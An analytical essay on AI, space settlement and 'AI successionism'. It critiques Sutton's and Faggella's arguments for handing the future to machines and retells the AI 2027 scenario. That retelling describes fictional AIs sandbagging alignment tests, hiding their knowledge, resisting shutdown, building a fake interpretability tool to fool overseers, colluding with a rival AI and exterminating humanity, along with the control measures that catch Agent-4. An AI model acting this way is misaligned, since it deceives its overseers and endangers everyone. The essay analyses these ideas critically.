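Like Penrose, some people doubt that an upload would experience the trip. According to a mostly AI-drafted summary in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), the philosopher David Pearce argued in a talk that ordinary computers cannot combine many tiny events into one unified experience, as brains do. He thinks even a perfect upload would be a "micro-experiential zombie", with no unified experience. Pearce suspects that the brain creates this unity through quantum effects, but he concedes that this is a conjecture with strong arguments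 against it. If he is right about uploads, a ship full of them could arrive and build a city that none of them would experience.

### The energy bill

The kinetic energy of a moving craft is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with v the craft's speed. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.155, so accelerating each kilogram takes 0.155 times its mass-energy, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. For comparison, Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

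| Craft | Energy at half the speed of light | Time for humanity to use as much | Time for the Sun to emit as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's probe, 30 grams | 4 × 10¹⁴ joules | 35 seconds | a trillionth of a second |
| Hein's AI probe, 260 tonnes | 3.6 × 10²¹ joules | about 10 years | 9 millionths of a second |
| Crewed ship, 10,000 tonnes | 1.4 × 10²³ joules | about 370 years | a third of a millisecond |
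| Ship for 20,000 people, 2 million tonnes | 2.8 × 10²⁵ joules | about 73,000 years | 0.07 seconds |

These figures are minimums because they leave out losses at launch and the fuel for slowing down, which could multiply the energy needed many times over. At 100 tonnes per person, the 10,000-tonne ship also holds only 100 people, far fewer than the minimum population that Hein cites.

The table shows that a civilisation with today's energy supply could not launch crewed ships at this speed, though it could easily launch tiny probes. A civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could launch the largest ship in the table with less than a tenth of a second of the Sun's output. Energy is therefore a reason for machines to go first, but once they had built the collectors, it would no longer be a good reason to leave people behind.

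### Speed, delay and who gets there first

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. The count of reachable stars uses the last figure. Launching at half the speed of light instead of 99 percent therefore puts about 97 percent of those galaxies out of reach. Ord's rule that reachable matter grows with the cube of speed would predict a smaller loss, but it applies to craft that maintain their speed, and these probes coast and lose speed. Settlers could recover much of the difference by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching again at full speed.

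Sending one 30-gram probe to each of the 116 million galaxies would take about 5 × 10²² joules, a third of what the single 10,000-tonne ship needs. The probes could still bring humans, in a sense, by carrying their genomes. A human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for one brain could hold more than 100,000 of them.

Settlers would lose far fewer galaxies by starting late than by travelling slowly. The three galaxies lost each year are about one part in 5 billion of Ord's reachable universe. A million years of delay would lose 0.02 percent, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years around 20 percent. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worth it if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what settlers achieve in each galaxy, by even one part in 5 billion. Spending a thousand years learning to build safe Founders,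 or deciding whether seedships are acceptable, would easily be worth it by that standard.

The main pressure to hurry would come from rivals. If a crewed fleet left at half the speed of light and a century later someone sent machines at 99 percent, the machines would overtake the fleet after about 100 light-years and arrive first everywhere beyond that. People in slow ships couldn't claim distant places by leaving early. They would need the owners of the fast machines to hold back, or the machines to leave room for them.

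Alien civilisations could offer evidence, since their machines may have had billions of years to win such races. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) simulated how many such civilisations there might be, drawing the unknown quantities at random. Artificial minds prevailed in the Milky Way in 48 percent of the runs and biological ones in 16 percent, while the rest produced neither. But De Visscher counted artificial minds as prevailing wherever there were any, on the assumption that they spread faster. Their share was still 48 percent when biological civilisations lasted as long as artificial ones and became roughly 100 times as numerous. The result mostly repeats the assumption, and spreading faster wouldn't necessarily mean that machines suppress anyone.

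So machines that cared about people could wait for them without losing much, or could carry them as embryos or data, though they might not be able to if they were racing each other.

### Whether life should go too

The science writer Giulio Prisco thinks people should accept that the stars are for machines. In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025), he points out that robots don't sleep, can replace broken parts, and can restore themselves from a backup if they are destroyed. He still wants biological humans to settle the solar system this century, because it would raise people's spirits and speed up technological progress, and because most people aren't ready to see AIs as their descendants. But he wrote in Terasem's journal in 2026 that machines will take over for the journey to the stars unless someone finds a way to travel faster than light. He hopes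 that uploading will let some humans join them.

In a later article for Mindplex, Prisco imagines that most AIs will eventually leave for the stars and the solar system will stay with biological humans. The AIs will keep a kind of embassy there for anyone who wants to upload and follow. This is a friendlier version of Moravec's partition with the same weakness: only the goodwill of the departing AIs protects the people who stay. Prisco worries about this less than most people would because, like Moravec, he regards the AIs as humanity's children. He also draws hope from the writer Howard Bloom, who expects humans to live within an AI civilisation as bacteria live in the human gut. But no one has shown that a machine civilisation would depend on us the way our bodies evolved to depend on those bacteria.

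Robin Wordsworth, who studies habitable planets at Harvard, would rather extend the whole biosphere beyond the Earth. In *The Future Of Space Is More Than Human*, he imagines closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars and asteroids, which would spread as living things and technology adapted to new places. He argues that people can't live for long surrounded only by machinery. The International Space Station needs more than a tonne of supplies from Earth per astronaut each year. Sustaining one person's way of life in an industrial country typically takes 3 to 10 hectares of land. Biosphere 2, a sealed set of ecosystems in Arizona that housed eight people in the early 1990s, had about 0.15 hectares for each of them and struggled with unstable carbon dioxide levels.

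Wordsworth adds that machines depend on the biosphere too. No machine in space has yet gathered raw material and used it to repair itself or grow, as bacteria do. The most advanced self-assembling robots start from ready-made parts. Even the quartz sand used to make computer chips is common on Earth only because of billions of years of geology and water, and it's rare elsewhere in the solar system.

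This is a good argument against leaving space to today's machines, but it's weaker against Prisco, who is talking about machines advanced enough to mine asteroids and build factories. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), a commentary on Wordsworth's essay, objected that such machines could even outdo life at reproducing. Life can reproduce only the species that are present, whereas a few machines with a library of blueprints could build an entire ecosystem of other machines. The commentary itself takes a middle position, in which machines arrive first everywhere and may one day help humans reach the nearest stars.

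The two writers disagree more about what is worth spreading than about the next century. Prisco thinks the universe needs minds and that it doesn't much matter what they run on. Wordsworth cares about the variety of living things and expects intelligent machines to become part of it. He also thinks that once humans are no longer the most capable beings, they will be safer in a civilisation that values other species. That seems right, but it helps only if the machines learn from us to value other species.

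Wordsworth's essay is about the solar system, but Hein and Baxter describe how his idea could apply beyond it. Their Philosopher probe could design microbes to suit a sterile planet before anyone arrived, since people need a living environment as well as walls and air. A probe that could do this could also settle the planet without us. Whether it made the planet fit for people would depend on the goals its makers gave it, and on whether it still had those goals after the voyage.

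## Sutton and Faggella's argument for handing the future to machines

Prisco's view that the universe needs minds, whatever they run on, barely addresses the people already here. Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella have thought more about them. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Faggella runs the AI research firm Emerj and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. Like Moravec, both expect machines to inherit the future and think people could be glad of it. Sutton mainly argues that this will happen anyway, while Faggella argues that it should happen if the machines are good enough.

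Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, calls people with such views "AI successionists". By her definition, they see AI as humanity's rightful heir and possible moral superior. They think it is wrong to hold machines back, or even to align them with human values, and they would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Samuel wants "a new humanism" to oppose them. Her definition fits Sutton's doubts about alignment fairly well, but it fits Faggella less well because he would reject most of the machines that might replace us.

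### Sutton's forecast

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton set out his argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

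Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. The four steps of his argument are predictions, and none of them implies that succession would be good. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, but spent the rest of the conversation disagreeing with Sutton about how to feel about succession.

The disagreement between Sutton and Patel is unusual in debates about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. New evidence about AI could in principle bring those two closer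 together, but it would do little to resolve Sutton and Patel's disagreement, since they already expect the same thing.

The steps about reaching superintelligence are the easiest to accept. David Shapiro, who writes about AI, accepts them in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), although he rejects the conclusion that machines should replace us, which he says he once believed. He points out that no law of physics makes the human body the best possible thinker, and adds that people always want a better machine than the one they have.

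The claim that nobody speaks for humanity is true today, but Sutton's argument depends on it staying true until it's too late to stop succession. Countries can agree on one issue without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case because it's worth far more money and is easier to hide. Sutton predicts that no institution will be able to stop succession, and he also advises against building one. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) told an audience in Los Angeles that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation.

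The weakest step in the argument is the claim that greater intelligence leads to power. Among humans, the most intelligent people mostly don't hold power. The claim is much more plausible when the gap is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, whose future now depends on what humans do. Even then, the less intelligent side need not lose everything when the more intelligent side gains power.

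Sutton discussed this at a 2023 conference in Toronto with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This claim is too optimistic, because humans have wiped out many species, often just by taking their habitat. Still, Sutton's four steps support a loss of human control much better than they support human extinction. The two speakers also agreed that individual decisions can change the course of technology, which is hard to reconcile with calling succession inevitable.

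### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton gave Patel several reasons to think positively about succession. One was that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things replicate, and parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who did know could change it however they liked, and the minds they designed could design others. Sutton counts the age of designed things among the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of starting it.

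But a change can be enormous and still be bad, like the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Sutton would need to show that designed minds are at least as good as replicated ones, and he didn't try to in the interview. He said that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. If our reaction is a choice, being proud of AIs can't be evidence that they deserve it.

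Today's AI also doesn't fit Sutton's history very well. Developers train large models on data and can't explain in detail how the resulting models work, so by his own distinction they are closer to parents than to designers.

Patel's main objection was that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, he said, and if we expected future generations to be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments. He also said he was open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel answered that a Russian who hated the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. This seems right, since a bad situation is a reason to accept some changes, but many others could make it worse. Having too little control over nuclear weapons is also a strange reason for people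 to have less control over everything else.

Sutton also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. That criticism applies at least as much to whoever builds a superintelligence, because they would be choosing a future for eight billion people who might not want it.

Patel suggested that we treat AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop anyone from giving their children a good education. Sutton then added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a large concession, because people could then refuse the change, and it would be bad if it happened anyway, as forecast.

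In his 2023 talk, Sutton described something closer to shared expansion. He said it was arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He excluded self-driving cars, but thought some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He suggested that people and AIs might be able to live together, as people with different goals already do. But people live together partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, while a superintelligence could use robots and might not need anyone.

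Sutton was blunter in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he told the magazine, because the "light of humanity" could go on without "meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, responded to Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page by saying that such people were playing dice with humanity's future, and he thought doing so should be a crime.

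### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella hosts a podcast series that includes *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Sutton. In the series, he asks researchers and policy people how to define and create a "worthy successor". By this he means a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life.

Wright (2026) talked with Faggella about two traits that such a successor should have, which Faggella's essays identify as consciousness and autopoiesis. In biology, an autopoietic system is one that keeps producing and renewing itself. Faggella extends the term to a mind that keeps discovering new abilities and new things to value. An AI that felt nothing, turned every galaxy into paperclips and never wanted anything else would be very powerful, but by Faggella's standard it would be a disaster.

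Faggella thinks that what matters is larger than any species, so he doesn't judge a future by whether humans survive. He calls it "potentia", the philosopher Spinoza's word for the power by which things persist and act. (Shapiro takes it to mean roughly "the spark of life".) Faggella compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while. If evolution had stopped at worms, there would be no music, friendship or mathematics, which no worm could have imagined. Faggella thinks that stopping at humans could be a loss of the same kind. So he would prefer a future in which minds keep growing and humans are gone to one in which humans survive and nothing new ever happens.

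Faggella is nonetheless in no hurry. He has argued that companies racing each other are unlikely to build a worthy successor to humanity, and that governments should coordinate to slow them down. Sutton would presumably call such coordination centralised control.

Nobody could tell whether a machine had met Faggella's standard. There is no accepted test for consciousness, and a system trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. People could watch whether the machine kept developing, but by the time they had seen enough, it might be too powerful for them to refuse it control. A machine that wanted power would also have a reason to seem qualified. The standard can therefore rule out some successors, like the paperclip maker, but it can't give anyone enough confidence to hand over the world.

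### Hanson's comparison with descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people hold AIs to a standard they don't apply to their own descendants. Even if nobody ever builds advanced AI, humans will change over the centuries, and our distant descendants will probably have values we would find strange or repellent. They will be much more powerful than we are and will run the world without asking us, but most people don't think this gives us a right to stop them. AIs would come out of our civilisation too and inherit much of its culture, so Hanson suspects a lot of the fear of AI is really fear of the future.

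I think the comparison with grandchildren works against anyone who wants to keep human values unchanged forever, but less well against someone who just doesn't want to be pushed aside. Grandchildren mostly take over as their grandparents retire and die, and the older generation has decades to teach the younger one. AIs could displace people in the middle of their lives. Moravec's comparison of robots with children had the same weakness. Patel raised the speed of the change with Sutton, and also pointed out that we don't fully understand what we would be giving power to.

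### Whether greater power means greater value

One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* summed up the most common objection as "AI Might doesn't make AI Right." Shapiro makes the same objection at more length, arguing that even if machines beat us at everything, it doesn't follow that they must take over the cosmos. He thinks Faggella would have to show that humans are inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks by whose standard they would be judged that way.

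Faggella can think well of humans and still hold that something better is possible and that it should have the future. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Most people think a human matters more than a worm, probably because of what a human can feel, understand and care about. A human is also more powerful than a worm, but power alone doesn't seem to matter much, since nobody thinks a hurricane has rights. Faggella could reply that new powers are what made new kinds of experience possible. That's plausible, and it's a good reason to create new minds, but not to get rid of the old ones, just as the existence of people is no reason to exterminate worms.

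Resources might be a reason to replace humans, because a star that supports humans could support far more digital minds. But even if humans kept the whole solar system, machines would lose almost none of the universe's resources. Only a very strict maximiser would end humanity for such a small gain. So someone can believe that machine minds matter enormously, even more than humans do, and still have almost no reason to want humans gone. How to divide the rest of the universe is a separate problem, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have worked on.

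Shapiro's other arguments are about whether replacement will happen, and they are weaker. He says that everyone wants to keep existing, so nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. But investors could fund one without wanting to, simply because they want machines that do more and more of what people do. Shapiro himself considers the possibility that people will give up a bit more each year until machines make all the important decisions, but he says only that he isn't convinced.

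*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that succession appeals to people working on AI because those who build something dangerous need a way to feel that they are on the right side of history. A low opinion of humanity helps, since it makes our replacement seem less tragic. This may well be true of some people, but their motives don't tell us whether they're wrong. Opponents of succession also have an obvious motive, since they want to survive.

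### The empty-universe objection

Machine successors might feel nothing. They could fill the galaxies with factories, libraries and conversations without any of it being good or bad for anyone. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares such a society to a Disneyland with no children. This objection is a serious problem for Sutton, who assumes that our "consciousness, if you will" can go on in machines. Faggella agrees that an unconscious successor would be unworthy, so for him the question is how sure we would have to be that a successor was conscious. Penrose and Pearce, for different reasons, would be very hard to convince that it was.

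A small example shows what the uncertainty does. Suppose there are 100 galaxies to settle. A galaxy full of humans is worth 1. A galaxy full of machines is worth 10 if the machines have moral status, because it can hold more of them, and 0 if they don't. Let p be the probability that they do. If humans keep n galaxies and machines get the others, the expected value is

n + (100 − n) × 10p.

With p at 0.6, the options come out like this:

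| Who gets the galaxies | Value if machines have moral status | Value if they don't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines get all 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Humans keep 1 | 991 | 1 | 595 |
| Humans keep 50 | 550 | 50 | 350 |
| Humans keep all 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who cares only about expected value should give machines everything if p is above 0.1. With more realistic numbers, the threshold is far lower. If a star can support 10¹⁶ times as many digital minds as biological humans, and each mind counts equally, p only has to exceed 1 in 10¹⁶. This is probably the strongest arithmetical argument for succession, and it doesn't require machines to be wiser or nobler than humans.

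But in the first two rows of the table, letting humans keep one galaxy lowers the expected value by less than 1 percent and removes a 40 percent chance that the universe ends up with nobody in it who matters. Many people would take that trade. One way to express this preference is to count the first good lives in an empty universe for more than the same number added to a full one. If value grew with the square root of the totals in the table, for instance, the all-machine future would score 0.6 × 31.6, or about 19.0, and the future where humans keep one galaxy would score 0.6 × 31.5 + 0.4 × 1, or about 19.3. A strict utilitarian, who thinks a life is worth the same wherever it occurs, will reject the square root but still gives up very little expected value by leaving humans a galaxy.

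It would be better still to learn whether machines have moral status before deciding. People could then give machines everything if the answer was yes and keep everything if it was no. The expected value would be 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100, or 640, which is more than any row in the table. By Ord's figures, waiting even a thousand years for the answer would probably lose very little value. A thousand years might not be enough, though, since some philosophers doubt that anyone can ever settle the question.

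The example assumes that machines with moral status would have good lives. If they mostly suffered, a universe full of them would be much worse than an empty one, and a galaxy of happy humans wouldn't make up for it. The example also assumes that people can be replaced by beings whose lives hold more value. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a person in order to create two happier ones, and on that view the eight billion people alive now have a claim not to be killed that doesn't depend on p.

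### Who could consent for humanity

Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Faggella wants people to be glad of their successor, so both need some kind of consent. In *Handing over humanity*, written when she had been in San Francisco for three weeks, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) complains that hardly anyone there explains where that consent would come from. Someone at a big AI lab had told her that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, which he disliked but preferred to everyone dying.

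Teslo says she has little to say to those who welcome human extinction. She is more worried about what she calls "handoverism", in which humans survive comfortably but an AI decides where civilisation goes. She doubts that democracy would mean much then, and she doesn't see how people could be sure that the AI was benevolent. Her complaint about consent applies even more strongly to succession, because humans might conceivably regain control after a handover but not after extinction.

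In a later article, *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports on a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about visions of an AI utopia. She concludes that Americans don't find Silicon Valley's versions desirable. If people dislike the optimistic versions, it's hard to believe that they would agree to disappear, though this was a poll rather than a vote, and Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity.

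A person can consent to upload their mind or leave for space, but only for themselves. Governments make decisions for people who voted against them, and we accept this partly because the losers can win a later election. Extinction would rule out a later vote, so a majority wouldn't be enough to approve replacing humanity. That would take something close to unanimity, and the people who would have been born later still couldn't vote. Shared expansion needs much less agreement, because people who dislike machines can go on living among humans.

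The hardest case for the critics is human extinction without coercion. Suppose people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AIs, and after some centuries the last human dies contented. It isn't obvious that anyone has been wronged. I would worry about how the preference arose. If companies had designed the AIs to be more appealing than other people, or a superintelligence had argued everyone into it, it would be hard to call the result voluntary.

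### Whether transformed humans count as survivors

Sutton's forecast allows for augmented humans as well as AIs. Many people who dislike the idea of machines succeeding us are happy for augmented humans to do so, but the philosopher Émile Torres is not. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the term "AI successionism", which Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström have both used. Torres thinks it hides a larger group who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to supplant our species, and who hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres sees the dispute between the two groups as a quarrel about which kind of extinction is best.

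Torres gives Sam Altman of OpenAI as an example, because he has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that it can be digitised. The evidence about Dario Amodei of Anthropic is thinner. He has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, and Amodei may not believe it either.

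Elon Musk's position is ambiguous in a different way. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, but he didn't say what happens to the bootloader afterwards.

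Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, and calls this the "coexistence view". But Torres considers it totally implausible, because we would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that they could put to better purposes. The resource argument is weak in the long run, because we need so little. It's stronger early on, when posthumans have only the solar system and we live on some of the most convenient material in it. The usefulness argument assumes that posthumans would keep only what they can use, but people who had just uploaded would still have parents and friends with bodies. It's much less certain that their successors would care about us a million years later, and Torres may be right about them.

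Suppose a woman uploads her mind and her body then dies. If she thinks the upload is her, she would say she has survived, and if everyone followed her example and agreed, they would all say the same. Torres would say that *Homo sapiens* had gone extinct. Both could be right, because one is talking about a person and the other about a species. Sutton's "light of humanity" is a looser standard than either, since an AI with no human ancestors could carry it. By that standard, almost any successor that had learned from our books would seem to count as human survival. But a strict biological standard would count it as extinction when evolution eventually turned us into another species, even without computers, and few people would call that a catastrophe.

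Shapiro thinks that many people would decline to change very much. They might use superintelligence to become healthier and more beautiful but keep the human form because they like it. If Shapiro is right, what happens to these people matters more than who wins the argument about survival. Uploading is optional only if those who decline can go on living as they are, raise children and keep some say over their future. Otherwise, the result is more like Moravec's future, in which the Exes absorb whoever waits too long.

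## AI 2027 and its two endings, one without humans and one with them

Sutton predicts that machines will inherit the future, but he doesn't describe the years in which it would happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes them almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with his co-authors by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The story splits into two endings after a committee vote in October 2027. In one, machines kill everyone and spread into space, and in the other, people settle the solar system with the help of a superintelligence.

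### The vote

The leading AI company in the scenario, the fictional OpenBrain, uses each of its models to build the next. By September 2027 its research depends on Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain has tried to train Agent-4 to follow a document of goals and rules called the Spec, but the training mostly rewarded it for succeeding at research tasks and looking good to its evaluators. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it cares as little about what humans want as most humans care about what insects want.

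Agent-3, an older model that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which would make sense if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. None of this is proof, but it worries OpenBrain's human researchers, who write a memo about it. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the government puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders.

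The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### The race ending

Agent-4 hasn't worked out what it ultimately wants, so it builds a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to collect power and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can settle the details of what it wants later. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the army. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which works in every test but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Most people are in a very good mood in December 2027, which is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their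 future.

For the next two and a half years, the AIs have good reasons to keep people alive. At first humans could still switch Agent-5 off, and they have nuclear weapons and most of the world's factories. The robot economy also grows faster while it can buy from the human one. Displaced workers build its factories, following instructions that Agent-5 gives them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Agent-5 also has little reason to hurry. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that delaying space colonisation by a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could reach. By Ord's figures, a delay of two and a half years loses about one part in 2 billion.

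China's best AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both governments hand their AIs factories and armies. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs' goals, though it supposedly wants everyone to flourish. People live on a luxurious basic income, most diseases have cures, and people grow more trusting with each week that passes without a betrayal.

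By early 2030 the robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and have run out of room. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

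After that, only machines travel in space. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and turned it into rings of satellites around the Sun. Laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms, look at reports of the research and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. A memory bank holds genomes and brain scans of humans and other animals.

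This takeover ends in succession. AI 2027 remarks in a footnote that, because of the scans, "arguably" only a few people died. Someone who thinks an upload is the same person might partly agree, but nobody in the story runs the scans. The office creatures are more disturbing because they show that an AI could want something close to human approval and still have no need for humans.

### The slowdown ending

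If the vote goes the other way, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate. Half a million copies now have to write to each other in English, and weaker models check the messages for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about its earlier research. All the copies say that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they can't coordinate the details, so they contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read an AI's inner workings and was hiding this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

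It then builds a chain of replacements:

1. Safer-1 reasons in English, and the company doesn't train its thoughts to look nice. It is still misaligned, but people can read what it is thinking, so it can't plot much without someone noticing. It speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.
2. The researchers try many training methods, read the thoughts that result, and keep a method that produces the intended goals. This gives them Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.
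3. Safer-3 is much more capable. Humans can no longer follow its thoughts, but Safer-2 can, and it helps to check them.
4. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April 2028.

The last step is the shakiest because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and nobody would discover a mistake until it was too late. Some of the staff beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind, which is also why the committee carried on in the race ending. In this ending, Safer-4 does turn out to be safe.

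### The bargain with a misaligned AI

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To compensate, the President shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sells it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. China can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks an alignment method that looks quick and hopes it works. The method fails, so DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too.

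In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to pursue interesting research tasks forever, gradually colonising the stars for resources, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 expects to help its masters fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds populated by Americans and their allies". Since the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in the Earth, so Safer-4 can do almost anything it likes there. In return for a few percent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

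Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a deal that enforces itself. They design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries replace their old chips step by step. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but China's leaders hear only about a peace treaty. In 2030 their own AIs help overthrow them in a bloodless coup.

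At this point in both endings, two superintelligences divide the future between them and build Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and the public celebrates a peace treaty. The difference is that in the slowdown ending, one of the two AIs wants humans to have a share. Nobody thinks DeepCent-2 deserves a share, but it gets one because it controls China's weapons and data centres and could start a war.

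Giving a misaligned AI a share of the stars may well be better than fighting it. But AI 2027 doesn't say how large DeepCent-2's share is, and even five percent (an invented figure) would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ stars on Arbital's count. The treaty as described also doesn't limit what DeepCent-2 may do with its stars. An AI that runs research projects forever might create digital minds for them and treat those minds badly. People on Earth could never find out about such treatment in about nine in ten reachable galaxies. So if the treaty did protect digital minds, copies of Consensus-1 would have to travel with DeepCent-2 to enforce it there.

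### Who would rule the settlers

In the slowdown ending, people eventually terraform planets and prepare to leave the solar system, while AIs think about which values to take to the stars. Humans and AIs both travel, but whether this is shared expansion depends on which humans control the AIs.

In 2028 the AIs are controlled by the Oversight Committee, which has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee has to approve any change to the Spec. Every member can read the other members' conversations with the AIs, so no member can secretly get superintelligent help with a plot against the others. These rules do little to protect everyone else from the committee as a whole. Most countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

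Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this can last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. Members who want to share power could go to Congress or the press. If the committee were split, it couldn't turn the AIs against Congress, and Congress might take control. A larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power might continue to spread until it returned to the public.

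But some members might be ambitious, or afraid of what an honest investigation would reveal about them. A superintelligence could offer them a plan that was non-violent, nearly certain to work and even democratic on the surface. If they accepted it, they could probably lock in their power indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the main part of this struggle would most likely be over by the end of 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

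The slowdown ending leads either to shared expansion or to permanent rule by a committee of at most 20 people. Under the committee, most humans might still live well and some would settle other planets, but only as long as the committee wanted them to. That is probably safer than depending on Consensus-1 in the race ending, because committee members have families and usually some sympathy for others, but it's still a poor guarantee. Nobody has yet decided how to allocate property in space, what rights digital minds should have or whether people may make unlimited copies of their uploads, and a permanent committee would decide all of this for everyone.

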